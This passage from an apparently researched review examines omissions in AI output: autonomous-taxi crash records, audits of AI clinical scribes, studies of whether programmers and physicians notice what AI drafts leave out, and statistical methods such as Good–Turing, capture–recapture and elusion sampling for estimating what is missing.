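The label mattered less here than in Tempe. Exponent found that the intermittent labelling did not affect what the taxi did after the collision, because at that stage the software treats everything except motor vehicles as it would a pedestrian. The decisive error concerned the woman's location. Koopman emphasises that the taxi had detected a car hitting a pedestrian a few feet away and then behaved as though it had no record of her. He argues that it should at least have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The two explanations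 are compatible, because Exponent identified the wrong input and Koopman identified a missing safeguard that would have prevented the dragging despite that input. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software, and Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that they would now remain stationary in similar cases.

Cruise's own account of the accident was also incomplete. Its first press statement did not mention the dragging, which its writers did not yet know about. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had been told, but those who briefed regulators told the truth about the other driver without pointing out the dragging. As Cruise acknowledges, they relied on a video that showed it, and connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel attributes the omission partly to a "myopic focus" on correcting false reports that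 the taxi had caused the accident.

### Why accidents give no rate

These records prove that blind spots can cause serious harm in real conditions, but they give little idea of how common they are. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The company's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its software in control, none of which involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. Nobody can tell from this list how often the software had misjudged the path of someone crossing the road, because harmless misjudgements do not appear in it.

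Cruise described its accident as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. That figure allows a very rough estimate of the injury rate, but not of how often the software misjudged where an impact occurred or lost track of someone nearby.

To estimate how often a system leaves something out, researchers have to examine its ordinary output, including output that nobody complained about. This is easier with clinical notes because researchers can compare a note with a recording of the consultation.

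### A census of three scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. The products were in everyday use, but the consultations came from two research collections, one of which used actors as patients, and from 40 scenarios the researchers had written.

A language model searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 errors. Eleven of the searches each looked for a particular kind of error, and one looked for anything else. The model rated 5,898 of the proposed errors important enough to check. Two models from different companies then read the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject each proposed error if they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed findings. Several findings can describe the same error, so the researchers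 estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

At least one confirmed finding appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The most common kinds were as follows:

| Kind of failure | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medications missing or wrong | 111 | A note records no allergy status, although the doctor asked and the patient answered |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A note names a patient after a chemotherapy drug because the real name is inaudible |
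| Diagnosis left out | 53 | A note gives the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
| Vague times turned into dates | 44 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific calendar date |
| Invented physical examination | 42 | A note of a telephone call reports examination findings |

Some of these errors would be rarer in a hospital that gives the scribe access to patient records. The share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8% if one ignores invented identities and dates. The missing diagnoses were all in notes from one product, and occurred with both of the templates the researchers used for it. This suggests that the omission is systematic, and someone who used only that product might easily take it for the product's normal style.

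Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing which findings the models had confirmed. One of them, who was also an author, agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and the other agreed with all 12. But they also judged all 13 errors that the models had rejected in their samples to be real. Either the models' standard was so strict that it excluded many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

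### Why audits disagree about omissions

Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings in the census, a much lower share than in earlier audits cited by Fox and colleagues. In one of those audits, reviewers classified 127 errors by two commercial scribes, and omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's. The share was 76.3% in a test of five products on 14 simulated consultations, and 86.3% in a study that gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4.

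The share of errors that are omissions depends on which errors a reviewer counts. Suppose a set of notes contains 80 omissions and 20 additions, so omissions are 80% of the errors. A stricter reviewer might dismiss 74 of the omissions as unimportant or normal in a short note, but only 2 of the additions, since an invented fact is harder to excuse. Omissions would then be 6 of the 24 remaining errors, or 25%.

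To measure how much the reviewer's standard affected their results, the researchers took 1,295 of the proposed errors and changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. The model confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in this sample had at least one confirmed failure.

The measured failure rate also depended on the choice of model. With the same strict instruction, one model found failures in 27.8% of the notes and the other in 54.8%. Differences this large could explain why the audits disagree, but the audits also used different products and consultations, so the cause is not established.

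Results can also look further apart than they are when their percentages are shares of different totals. In a trial in which doctors checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, 18% had an accidental omission. Counted the same way, the figure in the census is 15.4%. Another study, with 50 doctors, found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in notes and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts. Because the totals differ, those two percentages do not show which error was more common in a typical note.

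The census probably undercounts omissions in particular. It can include only errors that at least one of the 12 searches proposed, and models in the benchmark of clinical judges found omissions much harder to detect than additions. In the paper on that benchmark, Fox and colleagues also say that the census's strict standard likely undercounts omissions. The 31.3% is therefore best read as a minimum for these notes, less a small allowance for confirmed findings that were wrong. The rate ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% across the four sources of consultations, so the 31.3% is not an estimate for clinics in general.

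### Missing information in patient records

A scribe can work from the transcript of a single consultation. Other clinical tools summarise a patient's history or answer questions about it. The full record is often too long to give to a language model at once, so these tools first search it for relevant passages and give the model only those. A fact can therefore be missing from the output because the search did not return it or because the model left it out.

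Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* that such omissions will increasingly limit clinical tools more than invented facts will. One reason is that a doctor can check an invented fact by following a link to its source, but can check completely for missing facts only by reading the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

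Their other reason is that search methods have improved more slowly than language models. They cite a 2020 competition to find research papers on COVID-19, in which a basic system from the 1960s won the first round. By the third round, when developers had data for tuning their systems, modern methods were clearly better, so search can also improve quickly with good data to learn from. Hospitals seldom have such data, because someone would have to judge which of a patient's many notes are relevant to each question.

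Roberts and colleagues also mention an ongoing study in which the lead author had interviewed eight clinicians. All eight raised invented information as a concern. None had seriously considered missing information until the interviewer brought it up, but all then agreed it was a significant problem.

The argument is a forecast, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no large study of the harm caused by such omissions. It fits the results on database questions, where most of GPT-5's incomplete answers followed searches that had not returned everything it needed. But better retrieval would not be enough to prevent omissions, because the scribes in the census left out facts from consultations they had received in full, and models also omit items from lists that are in the prompt. Roberts and colleagues accept that models that can read longer records will depend less on a preliminary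 search, but they expect the records to grow as well.

### Learning what is worth including

A checker that looks for omissions in a summary of a hospital stay has to identify which of the hundreds of sentences in the patient's notes matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) base this judgment on summaries that clinicians wrote. They used GPT-5-mini to label 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital stays according to whether the clinician's summary reflected each one. They then trained a smaller model to predict these labels. For each sentence, the model outputs a salience score, which estimates the probability that a clinician would include the content.

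For a new summary written by AI, the method proceeds in three steps:

1. The trained model scores every sentence in the patient's notes.
2. A language model checks whether the summary covers each of the 100 sentences with the highest scores.
3. The system reports the sentences that the summary does not cover as possible omissions.

The language model checks at most 100 sentences, so its cost does not grow with the length of the record. Checking a summary cost 3 to 13 cents, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model score every sentence.

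Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked suggested omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries, without knowing which method had produced each one. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR, compared with 3.32 when a language model judged importance. The clinicians often disagreed, and both confirmed an average of 2.84 and 0.68 omissions, respectively. The review included no sentences that were unimportant or already covered, so it did not measure how readily the clinicians would agree with a bad suggestion. A language model also wrote a short explanation for each suggestion, which may have influenced the clinicians.

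These results measure precision. Lin and colleagues did not measure recall, which would have required clinicians to read each record in full. The 100-sentence limit alone means the method can miss a lot, since the average hospital stay in the test data had about 595 sentences, of which about 219 counted as worth including. Many of these repeat the same facts, so the method may miss a smaller share of facts than of sentences.

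More fundamentally, the model learns from what clinicians included, which is not always what they should have included. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the old summaries may lack important information. Fox and colleagues found such gaps in clinicians' consultation notes, a related kind of document. In one of the two collections they audited, missing facts made up 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies between notes and transcripts.

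If clinicians leave out different facts at random, a model trained on thousands of summaries can still learn that those facts usually matter. A shared habit is a bigger problem. Suppose the doctors' summaries at a hospital rarely mention whether a patient has anyone to help at home. The model would learn to give sentences about help at home low scores, so they would seldom be among the 100 it checks, and it would not report them even if every AI-written summary left them out. This would be a malignant gap in the sense used earlier, so a test against the doctors' own summaries would not reveal it. The review by the two clinicians would probably not reveal it either, since they judged only the sentences each method had ranked highest.

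## Studies of whether readers notice what is missing

An incomplete answer does less harm if its reader notices the gap. The clinicians who audited notes for researchers were looking for errors, often with a transcript beside them, but most people who read an AI-written summary or report are trying to get something else done and may have nothing to compare it with. Decades before language models existed, psychologists studied how well people allow for missing information. More recently, researchers have observed programmers and physicians reviewing AI output.

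### A car that won't start

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the main figures. One group of college students saw a full tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed.

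The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Those with a shortened tree should have counted failures from the missing branches under "other". Students with the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems, or 46.8% in total. Students whose tree lacked the first three of these branches should have given about that much to "other", but they gave it only 14.0%.

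Even the rise from 7.8% to 14.0% is weak evidence that they noticed the gap. If they had forgotten the missing causes completely and scaled up the remaining estimates to total 100, "other" would still have risen to 12.8%. The table gives the same calculation for all three groups with a shortened tree.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" if they forgot the removed branches | "Other" as they estimated it | "Other" if they fully allowed for the removed branches |
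|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. The first and last figures in their row come from 13 other mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics went about a third of the way from forgetting the missing branches to fully allowing for them, while students with the same tree made almost no adjustment. But the groups were small, and even the mechanics gave "other" less than half the share it needed.

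The instructions had told everyone that the listed branches "probably don't cover all possibilities", but this general warning was not enough to make people allow for the missing branches. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. A report that lists 8 of a project's 20 risks might similarly make the whole project look safer than it is.

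Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. The original paper, republished as *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), also found that people judged a branch more important when the researchers split it into two. People's estimates therefore depend partly on how a diagram divides up the causes, which could keep the estimate for "other" low even when someone has thought of a missing branch.

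### Programmers who ran the wrong checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's first solution. It was correct in two tasks, had a visible failure that automatic checks caught in another two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the remaining two. Participants had a full list of requirements, and they could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

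People readily identified the visible failures, which came with a comment pointing out the problem. But they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not, so confidence was almost no use for telling whether they had missed one.

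Most participants had not simply accepted the passing checks. The 43 unfixed defects divide as follows:

- In 6 cases, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone.
- In 23, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code.
- In 5, they tested for a plausible but different problem.
- In 5, they produced output that revealed the defect but did not recognise it.
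- In 4, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

One task was to add up the charges on gym members' accounts, and the defective code ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would not have exposed this, but one with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. A person has to think of refunds to choose the second test. LLM judges of clinical notes also did better when they had particular facts to check.

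A silent defect is not always an omission. In most of the tasks, the code applied a wrong rule:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Left people out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
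| Build a waiting list | Used the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

The attendance and refund defects are the clearest omissions. Participants fixed them in 12 of 24 cases, compared with 16 of 47 for the other defects, so the omissions were not harder to find in this study. But the rates for the two omissions were 25% and 75%, and with only two such tasks, the gap between omissions and other defects could easily come from the particular defects chosen.

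Omissions were also easier to find in this setting than they would be in a research report, because participants could compare the code with the list of requirements line by line. However, some people said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more carefully if the stakes were high.

Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three tasks and learned that they had missed something. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of these checks addressed the specific requirements. Their average confidence on the tasks with silent defects barely changed (4.17 before and 4.09 after). Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people.

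A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a report whose visible statements are all correct would be especially unlikely to prompt readers to look for gaps.

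### Trust in unchecked summaries

Some systems require a person to approve each stage of the work. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, an assistant for systematic literature reviews, which are meant to find and summarise all the relevant research on a question. The researcher must approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include, and approve the final report.

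After using the system for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a scale of 1 to 5, 22 (35%) answered 4 or 5, another 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to report more trust (correlation 0.30).

Islam and colleagues point out that the rating is an attitude after a short session, and that some participants may have understood "additional" to mean beyond the three required checkpoints. The result therefore does not mean that a third of users would skip checking. The study also did not measure the quality of the summaries, so it is unclear whether the trust was misplaced. Trust is also not quite a judgement of completeness, because a person could believe every sentence in a review and still suspect that the search had missed papers. Some participants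 apparently did, since they asked for the system to search more databases.

### Physicians and missed emergencies

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied how well physicians correct AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four:

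- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in a child whose symptoms the draft attributed to a stomach virus

The last two errors are at least partly omissions, because the reply left out an urgent warning. According to the summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately. Five caught the child's ketoacidosis.

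PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the average physician missed two thirds of the errors and only one corrected all four. Unlike LLM judges of clinical notes, the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, though both rates were too low to be reassuring. This is evidence against the view, supported by experiments mentioned in the first section, that people find omissions much harder to notice than false statements.

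The comparison is also rough. The difference between 25% and 35% is only two physicians, and the study had just two errors of each kind. The errors also differed in seriousness. Physicians should notice a missed emergency more readily than a misspelled drug name, so similar detection rates could hide a real difficulty in noticing omissions. The two kinds of error are hard to separate, too. The reply about the stomach virus gave a wrong explanation and left out the right one, and MedStar Health's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, a description of the study by the hospital group behind it, describes one of the errors as misstating the urgency of a risk.

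Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so some must have edited a draft and still left the error in it. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

A larger experiment on AI errors in general found a similar weakness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, to questions on which the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People mostly benefited by adopting good suggestions and seldom supplied a right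 answer that the AI had failed to give.

### When readers do report omissions

Physicians notice some gaps in everyday use. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of written comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

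Readers' reports show which problems they noticed, but not what share of the omissions they noticed. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 omissions and 10 inventions, and readers notice 20 of the omissions and 8 of the inventions. They would report omissions more than twice as often as inventions, even though they missed 80% of the omissions and only 20% of the inventions.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit that found six omissions and one invention in 50 AI-drafted notes. The invention was a record of a splint and a dressing that the patient never received, and five of the six physicians who used that draft removed it. For the omissions, the researchers checked the 36 notes that the six physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of them (58%), the physician had left out the same item as the AI.

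The researchers infer that the missing items were not very important, which may well be right. But it also means that many reviewers would have seen nothing wrong with the draft. Readers are unlikely to catch an omission they would have made themselves, whether or not the item matters.

*For the record*, a review that discusses AI-written clinical notes, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking can therefore be very effective, but many speech recognition errors are wrong words on the page, and the review warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify.

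### Length, citations and warnings

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and one in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These findings are about accuracy, not completeness. Citations could also make an answer look complete, since they suggest a thorough search, but a citation can only support a statement the answer contains.

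None of the studies described here directly tested whether the length of an AI answer, its citations or a statement of its scope changes how much readers think is missing. The fault-tree experiments come closest. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects on people's estimates. Everyone received a general warning that the list was probably incomplete, so the experiments show that the warning was not enough, but not whether it helped a little.

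Researchers could test this with the report that lists 8 of a project's 20 risks. They could give readers short and long versions, with and without citations, and ask how many other risks they would expect to find. The right answer is 12, so the researchers could measure each reader's error.

The same test could compare a general disclaimer with a specific one, such as "this report did not examine legal risks". The fault tree results give some reason to expect the specific one to work better. Students attributed 39% of starting failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief when the diagram named them, but allowed for almost none of that share when it did not. However, a specific disclaimer can only name gaps the writer knows about, so one written by a system would leave out the system's own blind spots.

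## Statistical estimates of how much is missing

Statisticians can estimate how much is missing without a full reference list, using the pattern of what has been found so far. Ecologists use such methods to estimate how many species a survey missed. In place of the list, each method relies on an assumption, such as the assumption that two reviewers miss things independently. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be far off without looking unusual.

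### Items that turn up only once

Good–Turing estimation starts from repeated random draws, such as animals caught in a forest or answers from a language model. It estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new:

probability that the next draw is new ≈ number of items seen exactly once ÷ number of draws.

The method works because an item that appeared only once is missing from all the other draws. The share of draws that produced such items is therefore the share that were new compared with all the others. Each draw is compared with one fewer than the full number of draws, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1 divided by the number of draws. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) applied the method to software defects that users have not yet encountered and found a small excess at every sample size it simulated. In one case, the average estimate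 was 0.293 and the average true value was 0.277.

A single estimate can be much further off. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote a limit on the error. With probability at least 1 − g, the estimate differs from the true value by no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/g) ÷ N),

where N is the number of independent draws from the same source and g is the allowed probability of failure. At 95% confidence, g is 0.05, and the limit is about 0.16 for 1,000 draws and 0.05 for 10,000. For 15 draws it is about 1.4, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

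Studies of language models often have few answers to work with. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) discusses an example in which a model was asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The model named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three countries appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new answer is 3/15, or 0.20.

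The researchers put the true value at 0.21. The estimate is close to this, but one different answer could have changed it substantially. If one of the two Kuwait answers had been Norway, five countries would have appeared once and the estimate would have been 0.33. If the Qatar answer had been Iraq, the estimate would have been 0.07. The researchers propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 0.5 when many items appeared only once. The correction can make the estimate more stable, but it adds no information about the missing answers.

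*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) presents another method for samples of about ten. If all ten answers are different, Good–Turing gives a probability of 1 that the next will be new, and if no answer appears exactly once, it gives 0. Neither estimate is believable after ten draws. The new method instead finds a self-consistent value by assuming a total probability for the unseen answers, calculating how much probability a sample of that size should miss on average, and adjusting the assumption until the two agree.

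The calculation also needs an estimate of how many different answers remain unseen. For ten different answers in ten draws, the formula gives about 0.59 if ten answers are unseen and 0.78 if thirty are. The method did better than several alternatives in simulations, but when every draw gives a different answer, the result depends heavily on the number of unseen answers, which is hard to estimate from the sample.

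### What a model would eventually say

With many more draws, it is also possible to estimate how many new items further draws would produce. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this for language models' knowledge of theorems and diseases in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases. They checked the names against sources such as Wikipedia and the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue, and merged different names for the same item. They then estimated how many new correct names would appear in 100 times as many further answers. The table shows the results for four of the nine models.

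| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because of how often its rarer theorems appeared.

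To test the method, the researchers set aside some of the theorem answers and predicted how many new names they contained. The predictions were accurate when the set-aside part was up to three times as large as the rest, but the totals in the table require extrapolating much further. At that distance, with a typical setting from the study, each theorem seen exactly once adds about 7.7 to the estimate and each one seen exactly twice subtracts about 26, so small changes in these counts can change the total considerably. The names within one list are also not independent draws, because a model usually doesn't repeat a name it has already listed.

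The result for Qwen2.5 shows a more basic limit. The model listed 763 diseases, and the method estimated that it had no more to list, but the Disease Ontology contains 11,872. The estimate may accurately predict what the model would output if asked the same question repeatedly, but it does not indicate that about 94% of the catalogue is missing. The model might well recognise many of the other diseases, or list them in response to a different question. When the researchers gave clearer instructions and asked for more theorems at a time, both the number of theorems listed and the estimated totals rose.

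Repeated draws from a model can estimate what it would eventually say, but not what it would never say. Suppose someone asks a model 1,000 times to name one risk of a project that has 20, and it keeps naming the same 8. No risk appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new one is 0. The 12 risks it never names don't affect the estimate.

### Two reviewers and their overlap

Capture–recapture compares two or more incomplete lists. Suppose two people review a project separately. One finds 20 problems and the other finds 15, and 12 problems are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 12 of the first reviewer's 20 problems, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the problems, the 15 they found are 60% of the total:

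estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25.

Together, the reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different problems, so about 2 should remain.

The calculation assumes that a problem one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose there are another 15 problems that neither reviewer can detect, perhaps because both are engineers and the problems are legal. These problems are on neither list, so all three numbers stay the same and the estimate is still 25. The true total is 40, and 17 problems remain unfound.

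This error can occur even when reviewers work independently and no problem is completely invisible. Suppose two reviewers each have a 90% chance of finding each of 20 obvious problems and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 subtle ones. Each reviewer finds about 20 problems, and about 16 are on both lists. The estimated total is about 24 instead of 40.

Falsely reported problems cause the opposite error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that if the first list is complete, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 divided by the second list's precision. In the first example, the first reviewer's 20 problems might be all there are, and the 3 that only the second reviewer reported might be mistakes. The second list's precision would then be 0.8, and the estimate would still be 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25. The three numbers alone are not enough to tell whether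 there are 20 problems, 25 or 40.

The same paper describes how software engineers have used capture–recapture to estimate the defects left after an inspection. An early study covered 13 review sessions, but the researchers could not check the estimates because nobody knew how many defects there were.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents, using a separate ledger to record the true number of actions. In the main experiment, programs replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro shut down and restarted the components that passed on log records. The estimate was based on two activity logs and a third record, the final state of the system the agents had worked on. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems. Counting those as failures lowers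 the rate to about 90%, which is no longer clearly above the study's 90% target.

With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. The shutdowns affected both logs at once, so an action missing from one was often missing from the other. Adding a third record that failed for different reasons made the method work.

Theodoro also simulated other kinds of loss. When the logs lost 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. It was hardly any wider than before, and an auditor could not have detected the problem from the output. Theodoro therefore recommends checking how the logs are designed before relying on the estimate.

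### How often models miss the same things

Two language models could replace the two reviewers, or one could look for gaps in the other's report, like the open-ended critic in Shin's experiment. Either arrangement works poorly if the models have the same blind spots.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same error. They studied false claims that both models accept, but the formula applies equally to problems that both miss. If the models miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the problems, the share that both miss is

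p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors.

Suppose there are 100 problems and each of two models misses 30. If their errors are independent, both miss 9. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both miss about 17. The models then find 83 problems between them, but the capture–recapture estimate of the number remaining is only about 3. A moderate correlation can therefore make the estimate several times too low.

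The figure of 0.36 is the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same family, such as two from one company. They used probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. Between models of different families, the correlation was 0.26, which lowers the number that both miss in the example from about 17 to between 14 and 15. The benefit of using different families was similarly small in their own data, where both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another type of probe, both models accepted fewer in same-family pairs (8.4%) than in different-family pairs (8.9%).

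Other studies have found strongly correlated errors in quite different tasks:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that a panel of nine LLM judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.
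- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

These studies measured wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence about omissions. The Airbnb study is more direct, since all three of its models consistently missed the same four classes of vulnerability. The problem may persist as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong.

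The study of Colombian law had a more encouraging result. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had only a few options. But the result suggests that combining several models' lists of risks could recover items that a vote would discard, as long as someone can check the additional items.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could prove that at least 11% were. It cannot detect shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim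 and reject the true one. It also requires a claim to test, so it cannot reveal a risk that nobody has mentioned.

### Sampling what the system rejected

In large lawsuits, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of hundreds of thousands. Software or keyword searches select documents that may be relevant, and the rest go unread. Lawyers use an elusion test to estimate what the search missed. The side producing the documents reviews a random sample of those the search rejected, as the law firm Sidley explains in its summary of the US patent case *O2COOL v. Deal Genius*. An order in that case, published by FindLaw, also required Deal Genius to disclose the sizes of the rejected set and the sample.

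Suppose reviewers read 300 rejected documents and find nothing relevant. If a share p of the rejected pile is relevant, the chance of this result is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper limit. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of documents gives nearly the same answer. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites a 1983 medical article on this problem with the apt title *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

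In a pile of 100,000, a limit of 1% allows for about 1,000 missed documents. If the search found 4,000 relevant documents, its recall is at least 4,000 ÷ 5,000, or 80%. But if it found only 100, the same clean sample shows only that recall is at least 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. When relevant documents are rare, a sample of 300 can easily contain none even if the search missed most of them.

A fixed sample size therefore makes little sense. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, a guide from an association of legal technology specialists, calculates the sample size from the number of relevant documents found, the size of the rejected pile, the target recall and the expected share of missed documents. To show recall of at least 95% in the example with 4,000 documents, reviewers would have to read about 1,420 rejected documents and find nothing relevant. If they found 2 relevant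 documents in a sample of 300, the best estimate of recall would be about 86%, but the guaranteed minimum would be about 66%.

This method's advantage over the previous two is that its sample does not depend on how the system classifies documents, so it can contain a kind of document that the system always rejects and that nobody has thought of. But the reviewers have to recognise such a document. If they recognise only half of the relevant documents, a clean sample of 300 allows for about 2,000 missed documents, and the guaranteed recall falls from 80% to 67%.

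ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewers may be biased if they know the search rejected every document they are reading. Reviewers may also have received different instructions at different stages. A more reliable test also samples documents the search accepted, so that reviewers cannot assume everything in the sample is irrelevant.

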